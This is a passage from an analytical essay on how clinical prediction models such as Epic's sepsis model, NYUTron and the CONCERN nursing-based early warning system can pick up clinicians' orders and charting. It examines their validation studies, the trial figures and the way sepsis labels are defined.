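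NYUTron's random test set has the same weakness. Its pre-training text covered January 2011 to May 2020, and most of the notes used for fine-tuning and testing were part of that text. The AUROC was 0.84 on the random test set and 0.80 on notes from June to December 2021, which the pre-training could not have included. This overlap may explain the drop, but so could changes in patients and practice over time.

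Researchers often can't check whether a large language model from another developer was trained on the notes they are using, because outsiders can't inspect a proprietary model's training data. MIMIC notes are available only to approved users, which makes it less likely that a model's training data included them through text collected from the open web. But *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes a medical model whose pre-training text includes notes from both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Li and colleagues tested whether the models in their study could reproduce MIMIC text word for word, but a model that fails to do so may still have been trained on the text.

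Memorization is unlikely to explain the main result of Zhu and colleagues. Their simple text classifier was trained only on patients outside the test set and still showed gaps of 15 and 22 points, similar to those of the language models.

### When a written judgement helps the reader

Jiang and colleagues make a good case for using notes. Information about a patient is scattered across laboratory results, images and earlier visits, and physicians bring it together in their notes. A model that uses the notes doesn't need a separate connection to every source, and the notes may record that a patient looked frail or that nobody at home could help. Removing every opinion from the text would discard some of the best evidence in the record. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their masking may have removed legitimate signs that a patient was ready to leave.

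As with a lactate order, how useful it is to pass on such a judgement depends on who receives the score. A bed manager with 300 patients can't read all their notes, but could use a prediction based on "home tomorrow" to plan the next day. A doctor covering several wards at night may not know that a colleague was worried about a patient that afternoon, and a nurse's concern may not have reached any doctor.

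The prediction must also be available while the recipient can still act on it. A readmission prediction made when a physician signs the discharge summary may come too late to delay the discharge, but a nurse could still call the patient the next morning.

Developers could test this benefit by comparing the model with a simple search for phrases such as "home tomorrow" or "comfort measures only". If the search predicts the outcome just as well, the hospital can send the bed manager the matching sentence, with its author and time. If the model does better, developers could measure its accuracy among patients whose notes contain no such sentence to see whether it adds anything to what clinicians have already written.

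## The Epic sepsis model and the orders that came before its alerts

Even a correct sepsis alert comes too late to speed up treatment if the doctor has already ordered blood cultures. Researchers have studied this problem closely in a model from Epic Systems that hundreds of American hospitals have used to screen patients for sepsis.

### A model trained on billed sepsis

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is penalized for large weights during training so that it is less likely to fit chance patterns. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotics.

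*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model ran at the University of Michigan's hospital. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the hospital chose 6.

The labels also came from what staff did. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, says Epic counted patients as cases if the hospital had billed for sepsis. He says it set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objects that billing practices vary and that clinicians miss some cases.

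### Definitions of sepsis that depend on orders

Researchers who test sepsis models often replace billing codes with a definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to the record. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three such definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States.

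| Definition | Main use | What sets the start of sepsis | Share of visits | Median time from arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | Two signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 1.7 hours |

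Sepsis-3 also requires organ dysfunction, but it times the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics. The signs of inflammation in SEP-1 include fever and a fast pulse, which the invented woman with sepsis had at 09:05. Under SEP-1, her sepsis might begin at 10:36, when the high lactate result provided evidence of organ dysfunction. Under Sepsis-3, it begins at 09:31, when the physician ordered blood cultures.

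Suppose the physician had instead blamed her confusion on dehydration and ordered neither cultures nor antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3 she would not be labelled as having sepsis, and a correct alert at 09:15 would count as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that their Sepsis-3 labels leave out patients with sepsis who never received this treatment.

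Including the orders makes sense because organ dysfunction has many causes besides infection, and a doctor's decision to test for bacteria and treat them may be the best evidence of infection in the record. Physicians could read each patient's chart instead, but doing so for 200,000 visits would be impractical.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance definition or had diagnosis codes accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

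The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Of the flagged stays, 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%.

Many of those 843 patients were already receiving treatment. Only 183 had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, which is about one in every 38 stays flagged and 7% of all the patients with sepsis. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) instead gives 7% as the share of clinicians' missed cases that the model found, which is a different quantity.

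Epic told MedCity News that the study left out the analysis and fine-tuning a hospital must do before it uses the model. It also cited a preprint from University of Colorado Health in which the model was more accurate than the health system's existing warning score. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases at Michigan, but not the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Retraining the model on local data could have changed the AUROC.

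Singh said the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins and whether billing codes identify it. He did not say that Epic had made an error in its analysis. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that supports him, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. The choice of label may therefore explain much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, though the patients also differed.

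The model did poorly elsewhere too. A systematic review by Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, put the model's mean AUROC at 0.65. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes. According to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a comparison of nine hospitals found that the model was less accurate where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who already have other serious problems.

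### Scores issued before the first order

Malcom writes that the 2021 study removed scores issued after a clinician had intervened. But Kamran and colleagues, from the university where the study was done, describe it as using scores from before sepsis onset. Treatment often starts before a patient meets a formal definition of sepsis, so the 0.63 may be based partly on scores issued after clinicians had recognised it.

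Kamran and colleagues set out to separate these scores. They analysed 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis by either the surveillance definition or a version of SEP-1. They treated orders for lactate, blood cultures, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as signs of clinical recognition.

In 3,193 of the sepsis stays (84.8%), at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of the sepsis stays, antibiotics in 23.7% and blood cultures in 20.0%. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

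The researchers gave each stay the highest score the model had issued before a chosen cutoff. Suppose the model gave the invented woman a 7 at 10:20. That score counts as a success if the cutoff is 10:36, when she met the SEP-1 criteria, but not if it is 09:31, the time of her first order.

| Scores included for patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
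| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 | 8% | not given |
| Before an order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | not given | not given |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | 6% | not given |
| Before a lactate or blood culture order | 0.49 | not given | not given |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The final PPV of 5% is about the same as the 4.9% of all stays with sepsis. Flagging one in five patients at random on arrival would have caught about 20% of the sepsis cases with a PPV of about 5%, much as the model did.

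### How much of the drop comes from orders

The University of Michigan's article about the study is headlined *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*. In it, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says the team suspects that some of the model's data contain clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. This is plausible, since antibiotics are an input and doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

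The ranking of the four order types is weaker evidence than it appears. Excluding scores after a fluid order lowered the AUROC least, but this cutoff removed few scores because only 29% of the sepsis stays had such an order, and the median one came four minutes after the patient met the sepsis criteria. Lactate and culture orders usually came earlier, so those cutoffs removed more data along with the signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

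To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues trained a baseline model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from earlier visits, but not orders. This is the reverse of the clinician-action baseline that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues proposed. The model's AUROC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before the first order.

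The baseline couldn't use an antibiotic order, so its drop of 0.09 must have another cause. Patients may have fewer abnormal signs at that point, and the record contains less information about them. The median sepsis stay had 22 laboratory and medication orders by the first sign of recognition, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria.

Epic's model lost 0.15 over the same change of cutoff, 0.06 more than the baseline. The 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the orders contributed, because the two models differed in other ways and the nursing scores in the baseline may also reflect a nurse's concern. Kamran and colleagues also grouped the sepsis stays by how many orders were available. Epic's model did worse before recognition in every group, but the difference was smaller when the model had more data. The researchers conclude that the drop probably came from both the reliance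 on treatment and the shortage of early data.

A more direct test would be to set the antibiotic input to "none" for each alert and count how many alerts disappear. Epic says hospital administrators can see the full formula, so a hospital could run this test, but the 2024 study doesn't report such a test.

### Comparing a few hours with a whole stay

An AUROC of 0.47 suggests that the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. This may be partly because the study compared the highest scores from periods of very different lengths.

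Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and many had a relevant order before that. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. The researchers don't specify in the article's main text how much of that stay they used. But in all three main analyses, the sensitivity and PPV imply that the model flagged about a fifth of the patients without sepsis. An earlier cutoff for these patients should have reduced that share, so the researchers probably used these patients' highest scores from the whole stay in all three analyses.

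Suppose a model gives each patient a new random score every day. A patient with sepsis has one score before the first order, and a patient without sepsis has two during the stay. Each of the three scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis ranks higher only a third of the time, and the AUROC is 0.33. Real scores taken 20 minutes apart are usually similar, so the effect is weaker than the difference in hours suggests, but a model with some ability to rank patients could still have an AUROC of 0.47.

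The same effect probably inflated the AUROC of 0.87. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, so over the whole stay they had about three times as many chances of a high score as patients without sepsis. Some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 therefore comes from the change in the comparison. The baseline's result is also harder to interpret, because the effect depends on how much each model's scores vary over time.

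Version 1 is still not a useful early warning. A hospital that runs the model throughout every stay receives the false alarms from those long stays, and the model flagged only one in five sepsis cases before the first order.

### Version 2 and local training

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees and learns from Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, Epic said that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

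Wong, Currey and colleagues say that the revision dealt with earlier concerns about methods, and they list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely weaknesses of version 1. But Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among the inputs of version 2, along with diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and procedures. Neither group specifies which drugs the model uses, so it is unclear whether they still include antibiotics.

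Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated locally trained copies of the Epic sepsis model at four health systems, using 227,091 encounters. The positive predictive values (PPVs) below are for a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before any order | PPV | Median scores per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 93 |
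| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 83 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 16 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 11 |

Among the patients the model caught, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Version 1 did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met sepsis criteria.

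The AUROC rises as the number of scores per patient falls. At Emory and MetroHealth, half the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. These patients had little time to reach a high score, and many were probably not very ill. This probably raises the AUROC, but it can't explain all the variation between sites. When the researchers evaluated each score separately by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the sites ranked in the same order, with AUROCs from 0.75 at Michigan to 0.85 at MetroHealth. The researchers suggest that sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier for the model to detect.

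The mix of patients also matters when comparing version 2 with the 2024 results for version 1, which came from inpatients. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 across all emergency department visits, 68% of which ended without admission. Among patients who were admitted, the AUROC was 0.75. That figure is fairer to compare with the 0.62 for version 1, although the definitions of sepsis differ.

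Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients from all these figures if they met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count result, because version 2's scores are unreliable that early without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Even the revised model often can't give a reliable early score until someone orders a blood test.

### A small drop that the label partly explains

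The revised model's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores after the first order. This is much smaller than version 1's drop of 0.15, but the definition of sepsis makes the two hard to compare.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues set the onset of sepsis under Sepsis-3 at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. Most scores issued after an order for either one were therefore already excluded, and removing the rest did not change the AUROC. Under SEP-1, where onset depends on signs of illness, removing the scores issued after those orders lowered the AUROC slightly. The unchanged AUROC under Sepsis-3 is therefore weak evidence that the model works without clinicians' orders. The labels used by Wong, Currey and colleagues also require cultures and antibiotics, which may be one reason the drop at their four sites was small.

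A lactate order isn't part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so it provides a stricter test. When Dutta and colleagues excluded scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless write in their discussion that they found no significant loss of performance before recognition.

The lactate result is also hard to interpret because the area under the precision-recall curve improved from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, and it tends to rise when the outcome is more common. One possible explanation is that the lactate analysis included mostly patients for whom doctors had ordered the test. More of them would have sepsis, and those without it would be sicker and harder to distinguish from those with it. The lower AUROC would then partly reflect which patients were included, not the loss of information about orders.

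The SEP-1 results give some evidence in the model's favour. Version 2 had its best AUROC, 0.94, under this definition, even though it was trained on Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 onset does not depend on a culture or antibiotic order. But SEP-1 also had the latest median onset, so by then the record may have contained more signs of illness and more of the doctors' actions.

### Evaluating one score at a time

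*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, shows how much the unit of analysis matters. The study tested version 2 of the Epic model, without local training, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system. Staff could not see the scores.

The researchers first gave each stay one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, so the unequal periods probably made the model look better here, although they probably made version 1 look worse at Michigan.

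Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the model every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. Averaged over the stay, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual scores over the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.84. Local training may explain some of the difference, but so may the way the AUROC was calculated. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and high scores were also most common soon after arrival. If researchers pool scores from all hours, a model can do well partly by giving higher scores to patients who have just arrived. Averaging hourly results much reduces this advantage because it mostly compares patients at the same point in their stay, which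 is the comparison a nurse needs when choosing between two patients who arrived together.

### Alerts that prompt the orders that confirm them

Once staff can see the alerts, the model can influence its own labels. Suppose a hospital runs the model without showing staff its alerts, and it flags 1,000 patients. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 100 of these patients, who then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the PPV is 10%. The hospital turns on the alerts, and doctors now order cultures and antibiotics for another 50 of the same patients, whose organ dysfunction is not caused by infection. These 50 also meet the definition, so the PPV rises to 15% even though neither the scores nor the patients' illnesses have changed.

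If the extra 50 patients really had infections that their doctors would have missed, the PPV would rise by the same amount. The model would have done what the hospital wanted, but the labels would look the same as in the first case. Independent reviewers could read the charts to tell the two cases apart, preferably without knowing which patients the model had flagged.

A test of the model's predictions before clinical recognition is also less strict when clinicians can see its alerts. If an alert at 10:00 prompts a culture order at 10:05, the alert comes before recognition whether or not the patient has sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a system for children that makes this sequence explicit. An alert to the nurse triggers a "sepsis huddle", in which staff discuss whether the child has sepsis.

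Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that visible alerts may have inflated the accuracy of version 2, but they reply that sepsis rates at the four health systems changed little after the switch to version 2. However, version 1 had already sent alerts at these sites, so the earlier rates may have been inflated in the same way. The silent tests, in which staff did not see the alerts, are more reassuring. With one score per stay, version 2 had AUROCs of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 at Tufts, within the range for the four health systems where staff saw the alerts.

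The effect of alerts on the labels also depends on how often doctors act on them. Li, Rathnayake and colleagues, in *Blood Culture Ordering After Sepsis Alerts and Subsequent Patient Outcomes*, studied a different alert system at a Sydney hospital. Of 4,092 patients with an alert and no earlier blood culture, only 16.6% had a culture ordered afterwards, and only 5.7% had one ordered within six hours. Sepsis appeared in the diagnosis codes of 32.4% of the patients with a culture order and 7.5% of those without one. The doctors may have chosen the right patients to test, or testing may have led to more diagnoses. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group of similar patients whose alerts stayed hidden. Still, the small number of prompt orders suggests that the alerts at this hospital had a limited effect on the labels.

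### Other systems and earlier treatment

Wong, Currey and colleagues note that other sepsis models, including COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Duke Health's Sepsis Watch, have generally had higher reported AUROCs than version 2. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch outside Duke, in the emergency departments of Summa Health. But an AUROC measured up to the onset of sepsis doesn't show how well a model works before the first order. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 on the same stays, depending on the cutoff, so comparisons between systems need the same cutoff and the same definition of sepsis.

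Even if the model performed well on predictions made before the first order, that wouldn't show that its alerts lead to earlier treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which using Epic's model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite a more favourable one, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. They warn that the study identified patients by billing codes and that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases.

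Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis code die before the hospital introduces the alert. Afterwards, 20 still die, but staff also recognize and code 60 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive. The odds of death fall from 20:80 to 20:140, a reduction of 43%, although the alert has not saved anyone. Producing the whole effect this way would take a large increase in coded cases, so a count of sepsis codes before and after the alert would show how much of the effect the extra coding could explain.

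## A warning system built on nurses' charting

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is an early warning system that deliberately uses changes in nurses' charting, such as when a nurse starts checking a patient's blood pressure more often than the ward's rules require. A doctor knows which tests she has ordered but may not know about these extra checks. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues tested CONCERN in a randomized trial, and fewer patients died on the units where staff could see its score.

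### Comments that nurses did not have to write

Nurses enter vital signs in a flowsheet, a grid of measurements and times. Hospital rules set a minimum frequency, but a nurse can measure more often and attach a short comment to any value. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) states that nurses often recognize deterioration through intuition rather than routine vital signs. The extra measurements and comments might show when a nurse has done so.

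Rossetti, then publishing as Sarah Collins, looked for evidence of this with David Vawdrey. In *“Reading between the lines” of flow sheet data* (2012), they examined the flowsheets of 201 patients for the 48 hours before a cardiac arrest. The 151 patients who died before discharge averaged 2.19 comments, and the 50 survivors averaged 1.14. On general wards, patients with three or more comments were 1.27 times as likely to die before discharge as the others (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.51).

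Some comments explained why a normal value was not reassuring. Of the 168 comments on oxygen saturation, 112 accompanied a normal reading, and most of the 168 described treatment, such as how much extra oxygen the patient was getting. A patient who needs a mask of pure oxygen to reach 95% is in more danger than one who reaches it breathing room air, but a model given only the saturation can't distinguish the two.

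More charting sometimes went with better outcomes. In intensive care, where hourly vital signs were standard, patients whose nurses recorded oxygen saturation more than once an hour were 1.96 times as likely to survive the arrest (1.06 to 3.59). Only 42 patients were in intensive care at the time, so this estimate is very uncertain. The study also could not show that charting predicts cardiac arrest, because every patient in it had one.

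A year later, Collins, Cato and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Relationship Between Nursing Documentation and Patients' Mortality* that nurses' entries beyond the required minimum reflect concern. *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* acknowledges that patients who died tended to have more comments in some studies, but argues that the severity of their illness may have caused both the comments and the deaths. Comments can still predict death in that case, but they may not add anything for a doctor who can already see how ill the patient is.

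### From entries to a coloured icon

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes the inputs of version 2.0 of the model.

| Type of input | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, comments and actions | 15, each split into usual and unusual times | Blood pressure reading, comment on oxygen saturation, scheduled drug withheld |
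| Topics in nursing notes | 21 | Chest pain, abnormal mental state, general concern |
| Time | 4 | Hour, day of the week |

For vital signs, the model uses the number of entries and ignores the values. A blood pressure of 80/40 counts the same as one of 120/80, but an extra reading at 2:30 a.m. may count differently from one on the usual round. The model also uses what nurses write in their notes, and a note that a patient is confused describes the patient, so the model does not rely on nurses' behaviour alone.

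The developers trained the model to predict the first of several events: death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned move to intensive care, or a call for the hospital's rapid response team. Nurses often call that team because they are worried. Some of the model's success on past records may therefore come from using a nurse's worry to predict the same nurse's call.

CONCERN's best-known figure is a lead of 42 hours over two standard scores based on vital signs, the Modified Early Warning Score and the National Early Warning Score. Rossetti and colleagues calculated, for each score, a likelihood ratio:

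L(x, h) = P(score x | event in h hours) / P(score x | no event in h hours).

A high CONCERN score 48 hours before an event had about the same ratio as a high score on either of the other scores six hours before. This does not mean that staff would have received each warning 42 hours sooner. The ratio also depends on how selective the "high" category is. The developers designed CONCERN to give its highest rating to only 2% or 3% of patients. If the other scores rate more patients as high-risk, part of CONCERN's advantage comes from its stricter threshold.

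The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), describes a system that updates the score every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see in the record, without interrupting their work. A double click shows the factors behind the score and how it has changed over up to 72 hours. The developers expected yellow to matter most, because staff usually already know that a red patient is deteriorating.

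### The trial

The figures below come from the 2024 preprint by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, and a summary of that article by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) gives the same reductions in deaths and sepsis.

The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems in the northeastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. Each system contributed a teaching hospital and a community hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to show the score and 37 to usual care, and compared 33,024 hospital stays in the first group with 27,869 in the second. They included adults who stayed more than 24 hours, and excluded patients in palliative care or with a do-not-resuscitate order.

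| Outcome | Score shown | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |
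| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.986 (0.929 to 1.047) |

The primary outcomes were death and length of stay. The table gives an odds ratio for readmission, a ratio of averages for length of stay, and hazard ratios for the other outcomes. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two groups, so the first row means a 35.6% lower rate of death. The preprint also reports an 11.2% shorter stay, and Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* repeats that figure, but a ratio of 0.914 means the stay was 8.6% shorter.

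Randomization makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of a hospital before and after it introduces an alert. But the trial randomized only 74 units, and chance left some differences between the groups. Twelve of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the intervention units, and usual-care patients had slightly more chronic illness. The analysis of deaths adjusted for both differences, but the analysis of average length of stay adjusted for illness and not for intensive care.

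The interval for length of stay is also suspiciously narrow. If average stays varied between units with a standard deviation of only 10%, a simple comparison of 37 units with 37 others would have a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points. The reported margin is just over one. Rossetti and colleagues say that all their analyses accounted for clustering, the tendency of patients on the same unit to have similar outcomes. But many patients moved between units, which makes the adjustment harder, and I expect the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

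### Which deaths the trial counted

The first row of the table does not include every death. The analysis followed each patient only to the first event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer. The published numbers confirm this, because in each group the four kinds of first event and the patients discharged alive without one add up exactly to the total number of stays.

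This matters because the score increased transfers. Suppose ten patients would have died on a ward, and the icon leads doctors to move four of them to intensive care, where all four die. The trial would record six deaths instead of ten, even though all ten patients died. Applying the adjusted ratios to the usual-care rates gives about 34 fewer deaths and 34 more transfers per 10,000 stays. Uncounted deaths after transfer could explain the whole reduction only if nearly all the additional transferred patients died, which is unlikely. It is quite possible that they explain part of it.

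Excluding patients with a do-not-resuscitate order could have a similar effect, because the exclusion applied to orders made at any time before the first event. If a yellow icon prompted a doctor to discuss resuscitation with a dying patient, and the patient declined resuscitation, the analysis would leave out that death. Rossetti and colleagues could address both problems by reporting all deaths in hospital for each group, including those after a transfer or a do-not-resuscitate order.

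### Whether the concern reached the doctors

There is a case for using a process-of-care signal like this one if it reaches someone who doesn't already have it, that person still has time to act, and the signal's meaning stays the same.

Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that "the nurse is already aware" of the risk. The icon is mainly for the rest of the team. But in the 2012 study, 36.9% of the comments recorded that the nurse had already told a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant. For those patients, an icon based on the comment would have repeated the nurse's message. Collins and Vawdrey did not know how often anyone read the comments, so the other patients' doctors may or may not have known.

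The increase in transfers is indirect evidence that doctors learned something from the score, since moving a patient to intensive care usually needs their agreement. The trial could not be blind because staff could see whether their unit had the icon. The protocol also provided for training, posters and local champions on the units with the score, so some of the benefit may have come from teaching doctors to take nurses' worries more seriously. A third group of units with the training but no icon would have separated the effect of the training from that of the score.

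The trial report gives patients' outcomes but not what staff did after an icon changed colour. The researchers could calculate the score for usual-care patients without showing it to staff, then compare the time from the first yellow score to a doctor's next order between groups. If the icon alerted doctors to nurses' concerns, that time should be shorter in the group whose staff could see the icon.

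The trial gives better support for the premise about time. If the lower death rate is real, at least some warnings came early enough to help. But the system showed no score in the first 24 hours, when many patients with sepsis already need treatment. Nurses also sometimes enter several hours of readings at once, which can delay a warning.

More transfers also increase the demand on intensive care. Liu, reviewing the trial for JournalFeed, welcomed the results but advised hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system. A hospital with a full intensive-care unit could not respond to the warnings as the trial hospitals did.

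### Whether the charting keeps its meaning

An extra blood pressure reading is evidence that a nurse is worried only if the nurse chose to take it. Suppose a yellow icon leads a doctor to ask for readings every two hours. The number of entries then stays high, and the icon may stay yellow after the nurse has stopped worrying. The same loop can arise when a model's score prompts laboratory tests.

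Nurses might also change their charting because they know about the score. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come might add comments to turn the icon yellow. Those comments would still convey real concern, perhaps better than before, but the model was fitted to records from a time when nobody wrote comments for this purpose. Another nurse might leave out optional entries to avoid questions. The trial's results are averages over a year in each health system, which could hide such changes. Comparing the score's accuracy in the first and last months would give some idea of whether these habits had developed.

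Hospital rules can change charting much faster. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* reviewed patients who had died in a department of gastrointestinal surgery. Before the system was introduced, none of these patients had a complete set of vital signs, because staff did not record breathing rate. Monitoring and charting increased significantly afterwards. If CONCERN had been trained on the earlier records, a routine breathing-rate entry under the new rules could have been treated as a sign that a nurse was worried.

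Efforts to reduce paperwork could also remove the signal the warning system uses. *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* estimates that 210,000 comments took 389 hours to type and questions whether hospitals need the comment function at all. Rossetti herself chairs AMIA's 25x5 initiative to reduce the burden of documentation. Hospitals could reduce that burden and keep the signal by cutting required entries and leaving nurses free to add their own, but a model trained before the cuts would still need checking.

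Automated monitors that send readings straight to the record would also make the number of readings a poor guide to a nurse's concern. Rossetti and colleagues expect that nurses would then add more comments to the data, and say they will adapt the model as charting changes. Their expectation is a plausible prediction rather than a finding, and an adapted model would differ from the one in the trial.

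There is some evidence that the signal can still work when conditions vary. The trial covered two health systems in different years, during a pandemic that left many hospitals short of nurses. But both systems had supplied records for developing the model, so the trial provides little evidence about how it would perform at a hospital with unfamiliar charting rules. Columbia University offers a toolkit for new health systems, and each could run the score for a few months without showing it to clinicians, to check it against local practice.

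CONCERN has better evidence of benefit to patients than most models of its kind, and its use of nurses' behaviour is legitimate where that behaviour reflects concern that doctors would otherwise miss. The trial tested the combined effect of showing the score and the accompanying training, under the charting practices of four hospitals. It did not test whether the score would still work after those practices changed.

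## Fixing the prediction time and cutting off later data

CONCERN calculates its hourly score from whatever nurses have entered by then. Developers train most clinical models on records extracted months or years later, after staff have filled gaps and corrected mistakes. A model can therefore lose accuracy when a hospital starts using it, even if patients and practice stay the same. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this loss for a model at the University of Michigan's hospital.

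### The same patients through two data feeds

The model predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. It is a logistic regression that scores every adult inpatient once a day. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, then ran it on live data from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing clinicians the scores.

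The training data came from a research data warehouse, a copy of the hospital's records that typically receives new entries between a day and a week after staff make them. That delay is too long for a daily score, so the team built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours. After the year of live use, they extracted the same patients' data from the warehouse and ran the model on it.

| Period and source of data | Stays | AUROC | Brier score |
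|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
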